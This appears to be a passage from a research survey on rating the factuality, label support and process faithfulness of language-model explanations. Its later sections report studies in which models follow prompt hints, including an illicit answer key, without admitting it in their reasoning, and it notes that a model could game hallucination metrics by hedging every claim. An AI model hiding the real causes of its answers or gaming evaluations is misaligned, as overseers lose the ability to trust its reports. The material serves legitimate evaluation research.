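Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the truth rule. The annotator read each question and compared the specific claims in the answer with the reference. If the reference did not settle a claim, the annotator could look it up. For "What is the capital of France?", the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as hallucinated because the date is wrong, even though the main answer is right. "I am not sure" does not count because it makes no false claim.

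A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.808 overall and lowest for TruthfulQA, at 0.690, though the samples are too small to support firm conclusions about differences between datasets. The main results use only the first annotator's labels, with no step to resolve disagreements.

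The researchers then had seven *LLM judges*, language models that do the rating in place of a person, label the same answers. One prompt stated the support rule and forbade outside knowledge. Another stated the truth rule and explained that "absent from the reference" is not the same as "contradicted by the reference". The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers, of which the annotator had passed 166:

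| Judge | Kappa with annotator, support prompt | Kappa with annotator, truth prompt | Passed answers wrongly flagged, support → truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 → 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 → 15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 → 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 → 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 → 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 → 42 |
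| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 → 13 |

GPT-5.4 was the worst judge under the support prompt and the best under the truth prompt, although the answers and the annotator's labels stayed the same. Its low score under the support prompt doesn't show poor judgement, since it may have followed the instruction literally. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the annotator under either prompt, perhaps because it read the support prompt more loosely. Nobody labelled the answers by hand under the support rule, so we can't tell which of these two models applied it better. Llama-3-8B, which was judging its own answers, was the exception. Under the truth prompt it flagged fewer good answers but missed 85 hallucinated ones, up from 36.

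The truth prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a detailed version of each rule. Over all 900 answers, kappa for the support rule was 0.409 with the short version and 0.305 with the detailed one. For the truth rule, it was 0.714 and 0.739, respectively. The truth rule's higher kappa therefore came from the criterion rather than the extra detail.

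A further experiment tested whether the support prompt was penalizing additions to the core answer. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding a word. People checked the results and discarded two failures. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. With the support prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions therefore explain more than half of these errors. Some of the deleted text was general advice or remarks about being an AI, not factual claims.

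### What carries over to explanations

The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to explanations, because it rated answers, and the references were often just a name. For example, one question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". An answer that adds that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria fails the support rule. The source for an explanation is usually longer and supports more, so fewer true details would fail. With a one-line premise, as many or more could fail, because an explanation often needs a fact from outside the premise.

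Two people who see the word "hallucination" on a form may apply different rules, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 may have done, so the instructions need to specify how to rate an added detail that is true. Valjakka and colleagues point out that even when raters agree on whether the reference supports an answer, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is true.

The length of explanations is another reason for caution. Under the truth prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, a length that many explanations reach.

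### What annotators need in order to judge truth

Measuring factual correctness requires a question that is only about truth. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators chose "yes" if an explanation was factually correct and justified the answer well, and "no" if it failed to justify the answer or was factually incorrect. The instructions include a sample explanation, rated "moderate", that combines a correct statement about the 50 US states with the claim that a year has 13 months. A gap in the reasoning could get the same rating. The form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses one criterion for both content absent from the input and violations of common sense, so a low score could mean either an unsupported fact or an absurd one. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) measures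 correctness better because annotators rated it on a five-point scale, separately from completeness and relevance, and noted which information was wrong.

Valjakka and colleagues let annotators search Wikipedia and the wider web. Annotators could also use AI fact-checking tools, but not as the only basis for a label. The researchers did not record how often annotators looked something up, so "true" could mean that an annotator found the fact or that it sounded right. A tick box for "I looked this up" would be an easy way to record these searches.

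The instructions also have to cover searches that find nothing. Suppose an explanation gives the captain's name, but no website mentions it. Cao and colleagues labelled such items non-factual, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* would call a sentence like this "fabricated". Under the truth rule as Valjakka and colleagues state it, the name would seem to count as true, because nobody has shown it to be false. These rules give opposite results for the same evidence, which is a good reason to let annotators record that they cannot settle a claim.

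*HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark with nine tasks, fixes one source of truth for each task and acknowledges that a different choice could change the verdicts. To build *HalluScore*, a set of 827 Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) dropped every question on which reliable sources conflicted. They also dropped all legal questions, because the right answer depends on the country. Someone rating an explanation can't drop such details, so the instructions should state the date and place for which a claim has to be true.

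**Expertise.** In the medical study, annotators saw the correct answer to each exam question. From that they could tell which option was right, but not whether a supporting statement about a drug or a symptom was true. HalluTruthQA, another Arabic dataset, used four specialists, in Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. The specialists checked the questions and reference answers, two trained assistants reviewed them, and disputed cases went back to the specialist. This works for 4,000 items with answers fixed in advance. Explanations are harder to check this way because each one can raise a new side issue outside any specialist's field.

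Checking details against the source first saves annotators a lot of searching. The explanation "The ferry left at 9:00 and arrived at 9:50, so the crossing to Mull, a Scottish island, took 50 minutes" has four details, and annotators can check three of them against the source, which leaves one to look up. But errors in the source then go unnoticed. If a study is meant to catch them, annotators also have to look up the details that the source supports, or at least the ones that the label depends on.

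### Commonsense generalisations

"Dogs are animals" is true by definition, so an annotator doesn't need to look it up. "People dislike rain" is harder to judge. Many people enjoy rain, but the statement sensibly helps explain why a man in a photo is running with a newspaper over his head. A strict annotator could mark it false even though a lenient one would accept it.

The truth rule covers only specific claims, such as names and dates, so it does not address how to judge general statements that have exceptions. That suits quiz answers, but explanations of commonsense questions may consist almost entirely of general statements. Wiegreffe and colleagues had annotators first read each explanation without its question, and recorded a statement as not general if the annotator chose "need more information to judge". This option separates "Dogs are animals", which anyone can judge without context,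 from "He is trying to stay dry", which depends on who "he" is, but it does not tell annotators what to do about exceptions.

Annotators can read a generalisation with no quantifier, such as "People dislike rain", as a claim about what is typical and accept it if most informed readers would. "All people dislike rain" is false because "all" rules out exceptions. "Birds can fly" is acceptable even if an explanation uses it to conclude that a penguin can fly. The annotator should record that faulty inference under label support, not as a false statement. People will still disagree about some generalisations, especially those about social groups or customs, so the form should include several worked examples.

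### Hedged falsehoods

Model answers often include expressions of uncertainty, and researchers disagree about whether these should affect how correctness is judged. Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported claim about the world that a model presents as fact, and an error as any other incorrect output. Under these definitions, a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty is an error but not a hallucination, and so is "I don't know". Adding a phrase such as "many people believe" does not exempt a wrong answer from being a hallucination. This makes sense if the exemption is meant for answers that express the model's own uncertainty, since reporting a popular belief does not.

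Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, kept this rule for a public competition on detecting hallucinations. Two annotators had labelled the HalluScore answers from 17 models, and their kappa for each model was between 0.94 and 0.977. The annotators could compare the answers with verified ones, and the models had been told to answer briefly, so annotators of long explanations would probably agree less.

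The competition also used HalluTruthQA, which has a stricter rule: one false or unsupported claim makes the whole response hallucinated, even if its conclusion is correct. In HalluScore, a correct main answer with a false extra detail counts as not hallucinated, and annotators record the false part separately. The answer "Yes, it took under an hour, and there were 60 passengers" would get opposite labels in the two datasets, which the organisers combined to train detection systems. The system that won on new questions scored 94 out of 100 on combined development data but 77 on test data from HalluScore alone. The organisers attribute the drop to harder questions, though the difference in rules may have contributed.

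When a false detail in an explanation is hedged, it is better to mark the detail as false and record the hedge separately. A warned reader is less likely to be misled, which is the reason for exempting hedged claims, but in explanations the exemption mixes truth with confidence. "There were probably 60 passengers" still gives the reader the wrong number, and if the label depended on that number, the argument fails despite the hedge. With the exemption, a model could also bring its hallucination rate close to zero by hedging every sentence.

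### Should a true addition count against an explanation?

Whether a true addition counts as a fault depends on what the ratings are for. It does if the text is supposed to convey a record. *SCOPE* (2025), which presents a training method for keeping models to their input, gives the example of medical transcription, where the output has to match the record and correct general knowledge does not justify distorting it. *HALoGEN* applies the same standard to all its source-based tasks, counting an unsupported fact as a hallucination even if it is correct.

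The case against additions is much weaker when the text is meant to inform someone. Cao and colleagues, like Maynez and colleagues, would allow true additions in a summary, since a reader who does not know who Juncker is benefits from his title. An explanation can likewise add a fact the reader lacks, provided somebody has checked it. Without that check, a rating form that permits additions also permits false ones, which made up nearly half of the additions Cao and colleagues found.

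Penalizing true additions is most misleading when comparing models' accuracy. In the Valjakka study, the annotator labeled 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's as hallucinated. GPT-5.4, using the support prompt, labeled 79%, 81% and 99% as hallucinated. The order stayed the same, but the gap between Llama and Mistral grew from 6 points to 18. Mistral's answers tended to be longer, which probably explains some of that gap.

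Whether a true statement belongs in an explanation also depends on how the task defines its labels. For example, the claim "The ferry reached a Scottish island" might be paired with a record that mentions Mull but not Scotland. If only the record counts as evidence, the right label is "not enough information", and an explanation that argues for "supported" by adding that Mull is in Scotland breaks the task's rules, even though the addition is true. If annotators and models may use general knowledge, as in SNLI, the right label is "supported", and the explanation is incomplete without that fact.

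## Faithfulness to the final label: does the explanation support the stated conclusion?

An explanation supports its label if a reader who accepted the explanation would choose that label, even if the explanation is false or does not describe how the model chose it. An explanation made up only of true statements from the source can still give no reason to accept the label. For example, "The ferry carried 40 passengers" may be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the crossing took under an hour.

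### Four strengths of support

Researchers use "support" for relations of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- *Compatibility*: the explanation does not contradict the label.
- *Favouring*: the explanation makes the label reasonable, so a reader is more confident in it than before.
- *Entailment*: if the explanation is true, the label has to be right.
- *Valid path*: the explanation starts from what the source says and reaches the label by steps that each follow, without assuming the conclusion.

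Let *S* be the source, *E* the explanation, *K* ordinary general knowledge, and *L* what the label says about the claim, here that the crossing took under an hour. The four versions are then roughly:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Compatibility:}\quad & E, K \not\models \neg L \\
\text{Favouring:}\quad & P(L \mid E, K) > P(L \mid K) \\
\text{Entailment:}\quad & E, K \models L \\
\text{Valid path:}\quad & S, K \models E \ \text{ and } \ E, K \models L, \text{ and } E \text{ does more than restate } L
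\end{aligned}$$

Applied to the ferry claim, with the label "supported", they give different verdicts on five short explanations:

| Explanation | Compatible? | Favours the label? | Entails it? | Valid path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There were 40 passengers." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Mull is close to Oban." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The ferry left at 9:20 and arrived at 9:50." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
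| "The crossing took under an hour." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The ferry left at 9:00 and arrived at 9:50, which is 50 minutes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The explanation with the 9:20 departure is a good argument, but its premise is wrong because the recorded time is 9:00. The explanation "The crossing took under an hour" is true, but it repeats the claim without giving the times that show why.

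The valid-path test overlaps with the question about hallucinated details, because it also requires the explanation to match the source. If a form includes both, the explanation loses two marks for the wrong departure time. Entailment is easier to combine with a separate question about the source, because an annotator can accept the argument from 9:20 to 9:50 under the entailment question and reject the departure time under the source question.

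### Ye and Durrett's two ratings

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, rated explanations separately for factuality and consistency. They called an explanation *factual* if it was grounded in the input, whether or not it was true of the world. They called it *consistent* if a human reader would see it as entailing the model's answer.

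They tested four language models, all now long out of date, on 250 items from each of three datasets. The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, and the models wrote their own explanations before or after the answer.

The first dataset consists of synthetic puzzles. One has eight sentences, including "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". The question is who hangs out with a student. Other people hang out with a plumber or agree with a student, so a model has to combine the right two sentences. The explanations almost always followed a fixed pattern, so the researchers could rate them by rule. An explanation was factual if both of its statements appeared exactly in the text. It was consistent if the statements linked up, matched the question's verb and profession, and named the person the model gave as its answer.

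The second dataset is an adversarial version of HotpotQA, in which each question requires two paragraphs and comes with two misleading ones. Ye and Durrett rated the explanations for this dataset by hand, but only for InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained version of GPT-3. On 100 items that more than one of them rated, their agreement on factuality was 0.85 (kappa). They chose half of the questions from those the model got wrong without explanations, so its accuracy here is lower than it would be on a random sample. The third dataset is e-SNLI.

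The table below shows InstructGPT's results. The last two columns show how often a rating matched the correctness of the answer, with a "yes" for a right answer or a "no" for a wrong one.

| Dataset and order | Right answers | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness | Consistency matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
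| Synthetic, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| e-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | Not rated | 98.8% | Not rated | 62.0% |

One HotpotQA item asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT named the right manga, wrote that it has 64 chapters and answered 64. The source lists 24 volumes for that manga, and 64 comes from a misleading paragraph about another title. The explanation is consistent, because the answer follows from it, but it is not factual.

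Another item asks who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson. InstructGPT quoted their birth dates, in 1835 and 1808, and then answered Atzerodt. Every detail matches the source, but the dates show that Johnson was older.

Ye and Durrett did not rate factuality on e-SNLI because explanations there often rely on commonsense knowledge that annotators cannot find in the input or clearly call true or false. In one item, the premise describes a woman following a toddler past a bench, and the hypothesis says she is his grandmother. The explanation for the neutral label, that she may not be his grandmother, is sensible, but no phrase in the premise confirms it.

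### Why factuality was the better sign of a right answer

Factuality matched the correctness of the answer more often than consistency did in eight of the ten settings where Ye and Durrett measured both. Consistency measures whether the explanation supports the model's own answer, so an explanation that misstates the source can still be consistent with a wrong answer, as InstructGPT's was about the manga. On e-SNLI, almost every explanation was consistent, so the rating could not separate right answers from wrong ones. It matched correctness on 62.0% of items, which is the share of right answers.

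For the synthetic puzzles, the link between the two ratings and the answer is a matter of logic. If an explanation is factual (*F*) and consistent (*C*), the source contains two sentences that together identify the person in the answer, so the answer is right (*A*):

$$F \land C \Rightarrow A, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \neg A \Rightarrow \neg F \lor \neg C$$

If an answer is wrong, its explanation must be nonfactual, inconsistent with the answer, or both. When 95.2% of explanations are consistent, nearly all the wrong answers must have nonfactual explanations. This is why factuality was such a good indicator of whether the answer was correct when the model gave its answer before the explanation.

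The two exceptions came from puzzles with the explanation first, where only 64.8% of explanations from InstructGPT and 47.2% from OPT, another model, were consistent. The published percentages imply that OPT gave a factual explanation but a wrong answer on 127 of the 250 items. It had copied real sentences that did not lead to its answer.

When Ye and Durrett swapped the order of the two statements in the sample explanations, the consistency of InstructGPT's explanation-first outputs rose to 97.6%, and the match between factuality and correctness rose from 66.5% to 97.2%.

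They also used this finding to raise accuracy on the answer-first puzzles from 52.4% to 74.8%, by going down InstructGPT's five most likely answers and taking the first one with a factual explanation. If the main aim is to catch wrong answers, it therefore makes sense to check explanations against the source first. Checking whether an explanation supports the label catches a different problem, in which the facts are right but support another conclusion.

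### A stricter test on e-SNLI

A stricter test gave a much lower figure than the 98.8% for e-SNLI. In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) asked whether an explanation supports the *true* label given the premise, which is close to requiring a valid path. Three of the researchers rated GPT-3's explanations for 20 e-SNLI items, with a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance) of 0.7. Only 45% of the explanations that GPT-3 had written for the true label passed. The models and samples differ from those in the 2022 study, and 20 items is very few, but the stricter criterion probably accounts for much of the gap.

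The same raters found that 95% of the explanations used wording typical of their label, such as "implies" for entailment. Many explanations therefore used the wording of the right kind of argument without making that argument. The wording was enough for a small classifier that Zhou and colleagues had trained to make predictions from the explanations. When they randomly replaced nouns and verbs in an explanation, which destroyed its content but kept phrases such as "not know", the classifier changed its prediction only 4.5% of the time. The wording could also mislead an annotator who is working quickly.

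### Explanations that restate the label

A model can pass the entailment test every time by repeating its conclusion. Ye and Durrett give an e-SNLI example with the premise that a dog is running on grass and the hypothesis that a dog is playing outside. The correct label was neutral, but the model answered "true" and explained that "a dog playing outside implies that the dog is playing outside". An annotator might accept this as support because it agrees with the model's answer, but it doesn't show why running would imply playing.

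Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, dealt with restatement by splitting the rating into two steps. Annotators saw a question, an answer and an explanation, and first decided whether the explanation justified the answer. If they chose "no", it scored −1. If they chose "yes", they judged how much information it added beyond the question and answer:

| Does it justify the answer? | Additional information | Score |
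|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | −1 |
| Yes | None | 0 |
| Yes | Little | 1 |
| Yes | Some | 2 |
| Yes | Sufficient | 3 |

Under the instructions, an explanation supports the answer if it is about the answer and makes the annotator more confident that the answer is right. A bare restatement can pass this step, but it then scores 0.

Four models wrote explanations for 229 yes-or-no questions that each required several facts, and three crowd workers rated each explanation. The average scores were 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for Llama 2 and 0.39 for Flan-T5, a smaller model. An explanation could score low because it failed to justify the answer or because it added little to it, and the averages don't separate the two. Reporting the share of raters' "no" answers separately would avoid this.

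An explanation can state the label and still be useful. When Sun and colleagues compared ECQA and CoS-E, they also asked annotators whether each explanation gave away the correct answer. By majority vote, 83.3% of the ECQA explanations did, compared with 43.3% of the CoS-E ones. Most of the ECQA explanations also added useful background. In the hand-sorted CoS-E development set, 44.8% of the explanations gave away the answer and added no useful background.

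Sun and colleagues also checked the result by hiding the question and asking annotators to pick the answer from the options using only the explanation. Annotators picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA explanations and 43% of CoS-E ones. This is a useful test of whether an explanation points to its label, because annotators aren't shown a label they could simply approve. However, an explanation that only restates the label passes easily.

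In another test, the researchers wrote bare restatements of the question and answer and asked annotators which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. Annotators preferred the ECQA explanation for 73% of questions and the restatement for 9%. They rejected both for 14% and accepted either for 4%. The longer explanation was usually, but not always, an improvement on the restatement.

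Restatement distorts automatic measures too. Many of them train a model to predict the label with and without the explanation and treat the improvement as a sign of quality. By one such measure, the sentence "The answer is True" scored 0.406, and relevant facts that people had collected scored only 0.138. Jiang and colleagues designed their own metric to discount words that give away the label. It finds those words with a small model, rewrites them to suit other labels, and trains a predictor on all the versions so that it learns to ignore them. The score is

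$$\hat{S} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\Phi}(y \mid x, r) - \log p_{\Theta}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the label and *r* the explanation. Φ is the predictor trained to ignore giveaways, and Θ is one that never sees an explanation. The collected facts scored 0.115, or 0.119 with "The answer is True" added, and that sentence alone scored 0.038. The metric's correlation with human scores for individual explanations was 0.36, which is better than the 0.05 of an earlier metric but too weak to replace raters. It also does not check whether an explanation is true.

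### Hard cases

**Missing premises.** One question in the Jiang study is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, and the given answer is yes. A model's explanation gives the wall's length as 1,948 km and the teams' locations as Los Angeles and Chicago, but leaves out the distance between the cities. Many readers would accept this as support. The distance is about 2,800 km, so adding it makes the explanation support "no". Annotators need to know whether they may fill such gaps from memory or have to look up the missing facts.

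An explanation can fail to support an answer because the answer is the wrong kind of thing. InstructGPT was asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based. It answered "Cheshire Phoenix" and explained that DiNunno plays for the Cheshire Phoenix, which is based in Ellesmere Port. The explanation is correct and contains the right answer, but the model answered with the team's name instead of its location. Ye and Durrett classed the explanation as inconsistent with the answer. A lenient annotator might rate it consistent because everything in it is about the Cheshire Phoenix.

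**Neutral labels.** To support "neutral" or "not enough information", an explanation has to show that the source neither confirms nor rules out the claim. Models sometimes give that argument for a different label. In another e-SNLI item, the premise describes a silhouette at the bottom of an escalator, and the hypothesis is that it is creeping out the children. The model answered "false" because the silhouette is "not necessarily" doing so. That reason supports "neutral", and it fails even the favouring test for "false" if the annotator distinguishes the two labels.

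In a multiple-choice question, a reason may apply equally well to more than one option. "Monkeys live there" is true of both Thailand and a zoo, so it does not explain which one is the right place to find a monkey in the wild. Mishra and colleagues had annotators rate how well an explanation supported the chosen option, how convincingly it refuted the others, and whether it was sufficient to justify the choice. For commonsense questions, overall acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with sufficiency, 0.70 with refutation and 0.54 with support. Raters seem to have wanted explanations to do more than support the chosen option.

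### Which answer does the text favour?

Annotators can also name the answer that a text favours, and researchers can then compare that answer with the label. Han, Lee and Do (2026) used this approach in *RFEval* for models that write a long reasoning text, sometimes a shorter explanation, and then an answer. Eight graduate students recorded which answer each part favoured, and they could choose "I don't know". The researchers had planted flawed reasoning in some outputs to test process faithfulness, so the students also recorded whether the model's later text explicitly identified the flaw.

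Across 1,035 judgements, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.921 for the favoured answer and 0.700 for whether the text identified the flaw. The favoured answer is usually easy to see. Deciding whether a model has pointed out a specific error is harder, because it may correct a figure without mentioning the mistake, or express a general doubt that could refer to several steps. The kappa of 0.921 is therefore evidence that people agree on which answer an argument favours, but not that they would agree on whether the argument is valid.

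Han and colleagues then used o3, an OpenAI model, to make the same judgements on a larger scale. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.921 for the favoured answer and 0.703 for the flaw, about the same as between two people. o3 judged that the parts of an output agreed, or that the model explained its change of answer, in 99.1% of Qwen3-32B's unaltered outputs and 92.6% of those from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On mathematics, the figures were 98.5% for GPT-5.1 and 99.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outright mismatches like the one about the birth dates were uncommon in these 2025 models, so this weak test no longer distinguishes much between the best of them.

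Some results were below the averages. When the DeepSeek model had to decide whether a scientific paper was acceptable, only 66.0% of its outputs were internally consistent. Across all tasks, 84% of its mismatches were between the reasoning and the shorter explanation that followed, so an annotator who saw only the explanation and the answer would miss them.

### Should a good argument for a wrong label score well?

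Suppose the ferry had arrived at 10:10, and a model still labelled the claim "supported", explaining that "the ferry left at 9:20 and arrived at 10:10, which is 50 minutes". The label is wrong because the ferry left at 9:00 and the crossing took 70 minutes, but the label still follows from the explanation.

If the rating is meant to measure label support, the explanation should score well. Jiang and colleagues told annotators that the answer might be wrong and that they should ignore this. If annotators lowered their ratings for wrong answers, the score would partly repeat the model's accuracy, which researchers can measure without annotators. An explanation that argues openly for a wrong label can also help a reader find the mistake. Here a reader can compare the 9:20 departure with the record. If the model had written "70 minutes" next to the label "supported", the reader would know that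 something was wrong but not why the model had chosen that label.

A persuasive explanation for a wrong label should score badly if the rating decides what users see or which explanations to reuse as training examples. Ye and Durrett warn that fluent explanations can persuade people to believe wrong answers, and a high score would favour those explanations. Zhou and colleagues' criterion suits this purpose because it measures whether an explanation supports the true label, whatever label it was meant to justify. They also had GPT-3 write explanations for false labels, and 15% of these passed. Those explanations supported the true label, so they failed to justify the false label GPT-3 had been given.

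Much of this disagreement disappears once the strength of support is clear. An explanation can entail a wrong label only if it contains a false premise, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. If raters answer separate questions about entailment and the source, the 9:20 explanation gets a high mark for entailment and a low mark for the source, which shows where the model went wrong. This reasoning assumes that the official label is right, and annotators who disagree with the label need a way to say so without changing their rating of the argument.

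Mishra and colleagues studied what happens when users see justifications of wrong answers. Their 22 participants, all from an industrial research lab, each answered 15 commonsense and elementary science questions. After each one, they saw a model's answer and an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written to justify that answer, whether or not it was correct. The answering model was 66% accurate for half of the participants and 90% accurate for the other half. Those with the less accurate model rated the explanations as less helpful, even when they agreed with the answer, and later reported less confidence in the explanations.

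Every participant saw explanations, so the study cannot show that justifying wrong answers erodes trust, as the researchers conclude it does. Trust might have fallen just as far if the model had given the same wrong answers without justification. Lower trust is also a reasonable response to a model that is wrong a third of the time, so the result alone is not a reason to rate such explanations lower.

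Mishra and colleagues also tried withholding explanations of doubtful answers. GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, and if its most common answer differed from the model's, the system did not justify the model's answer. This filter caught 187 of 321 wrong answers to commonsense questions and 110 of 155 to science questions. The researchers warn that it could make a system look more reliable than it is, since users would see fewer of its mistakes. The remaining errors, on which both models agreed, would still be shown with a justification.

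## Support for the label versus the model's actual reasoning

An explanation can make a good case for a label without reporting what actually led the model to choose it. Such an explanation has label support but lacks *process faithfulness*. Annotators can judge label support from the explanation and the label. Process faithfulness also depends on what happened inside the model, and researchers disagree about whether people can rate it at all.

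### The argument that people cannot rate it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise researchers to keep human judgement out of any evaluation of process faithfulness, which they simply call "faithfulness". Spelled out, their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.
2. To check a description, a person needs some knowledge of the thing described that does not come from the description itself.
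3. Annotators have no such knowledge of the model.
4. Annotators therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, and their ratings measure its plausibility, or how convincing they find it.

Jacovi and Goldberg justify the third step by saying of people that "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They leave the second step implicit, but the argument depends on it. They add that, for similar reasons, people can't supply correct answers for checking an automatic method.

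They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. The distinction matters most when someone relies on the explanation to know how the model decided. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false account of how the model reached it may be worse than none.

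The argument is a good objection to simply asking annotators whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Its last step goes slightly too far, because ratings can measure more than plausibility. An annotator can confirm that a detail is in the source, or that a label follows from an explanation, without finding the explanation convincing. The third step is also too strong as a general rule. Someone can know one cause of a model's answer without understanding the rest of the model, just as someone who unplugs a lamp knows why it went out without understanding electricity.

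In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg redefine faithfulness as naming the actual causes of a decision, and add that readers must also understand the explanation correctly. They examined systems in which one component picks out words from a text and another predicts the label from those words. Researchers had called such explanations faithful because the second component receives no other input. But when Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the system's decision from only the positions of the chosen words, it was right for 35% to 42% of news articles, where chance was 25%. This doesn't prove that the systems used the positions, but it means that a reader who assumes the words' meaning drove the decision could be wrong.

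### A hint in the prompt

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) give the standard example in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their written reasoning and gave other grounds for the new answers instead.

The same thing could happen with the ferry claim. Suppose a model misreads the record and labels the claim "refuted". Researchers then add a line to the prompt in which a ferry expert gives the answer as "supported", and the model switches to "supported". The table compares two explanations it might write:

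| Explanation | Is every detail in the source? | Is every detail true? | Does it support the label? | Does it report the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The prompt gave an expert's answer, and I followed it." | No, added | Yes | Weakly | Yes |

The explanation that omits the cause passes all three rating questions, while the accurate report does worse on two of them. Using these ratings to choose which explanations to show users, or to train a model on, would favour explanations that omit the cause.

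In this example the hint leads to the right label. Researchers often use hints that point to wrong answers. A careful annotator may then find a flaw, because either a detail is false or the label does not follow from the explanation. But the annotator still can't tell that the model used a hint, because a model that had misread the record could have written the same sentence. If the claim is a matter of judgement, such as "The crossing was quick", there may be no flaw to find, whether the hint points to the right label or the wrong one.

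The models from 2023 are now obsolete, but later tests still find omissions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which steered it towards the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and another gave an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without permission. Young counted a hint as influential if

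$$a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}},$$

that is, if the answer with the hint differed from the original answer and matched the option that the hint suggested. The five hints that added text to the prompt did this 10,276 times. According to a language model that Young used as a judge, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The figure for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%), the professor less often (53.9%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

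*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an earlier study with the same six types of hint, found much lower rates of acknowledgement: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The difference is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

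Some of Young's cases may not have been due to the hint. A model that changes its answer to a four-option question for an unrelated reason will land on the hinted option about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so a switch to the hinted wrong answer is easier to attribute to the hint than to the model's own errors.

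An annotator who reads only a model's final answer will usually find no trace of the hint. Young found keywords related to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and the question asked only for an option.

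### Do unfaithful explanations leave visible signs?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept in *FaithCoT-Bench* that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, but argue that unfaithful explanations often leave traces in the text that experts can recognise. They cite as support Jacovi and Goldberg, who had argued that people can't make this judgement, and an article from the journal *Faith and Philosophy*.

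They collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts on language model reasoning labelled the texts in three rounds:

1. Each expert independently recorded whether a text was faithful and how confident they were. If they judged it unfaithful, they also recorded the reason and the steps responsible.
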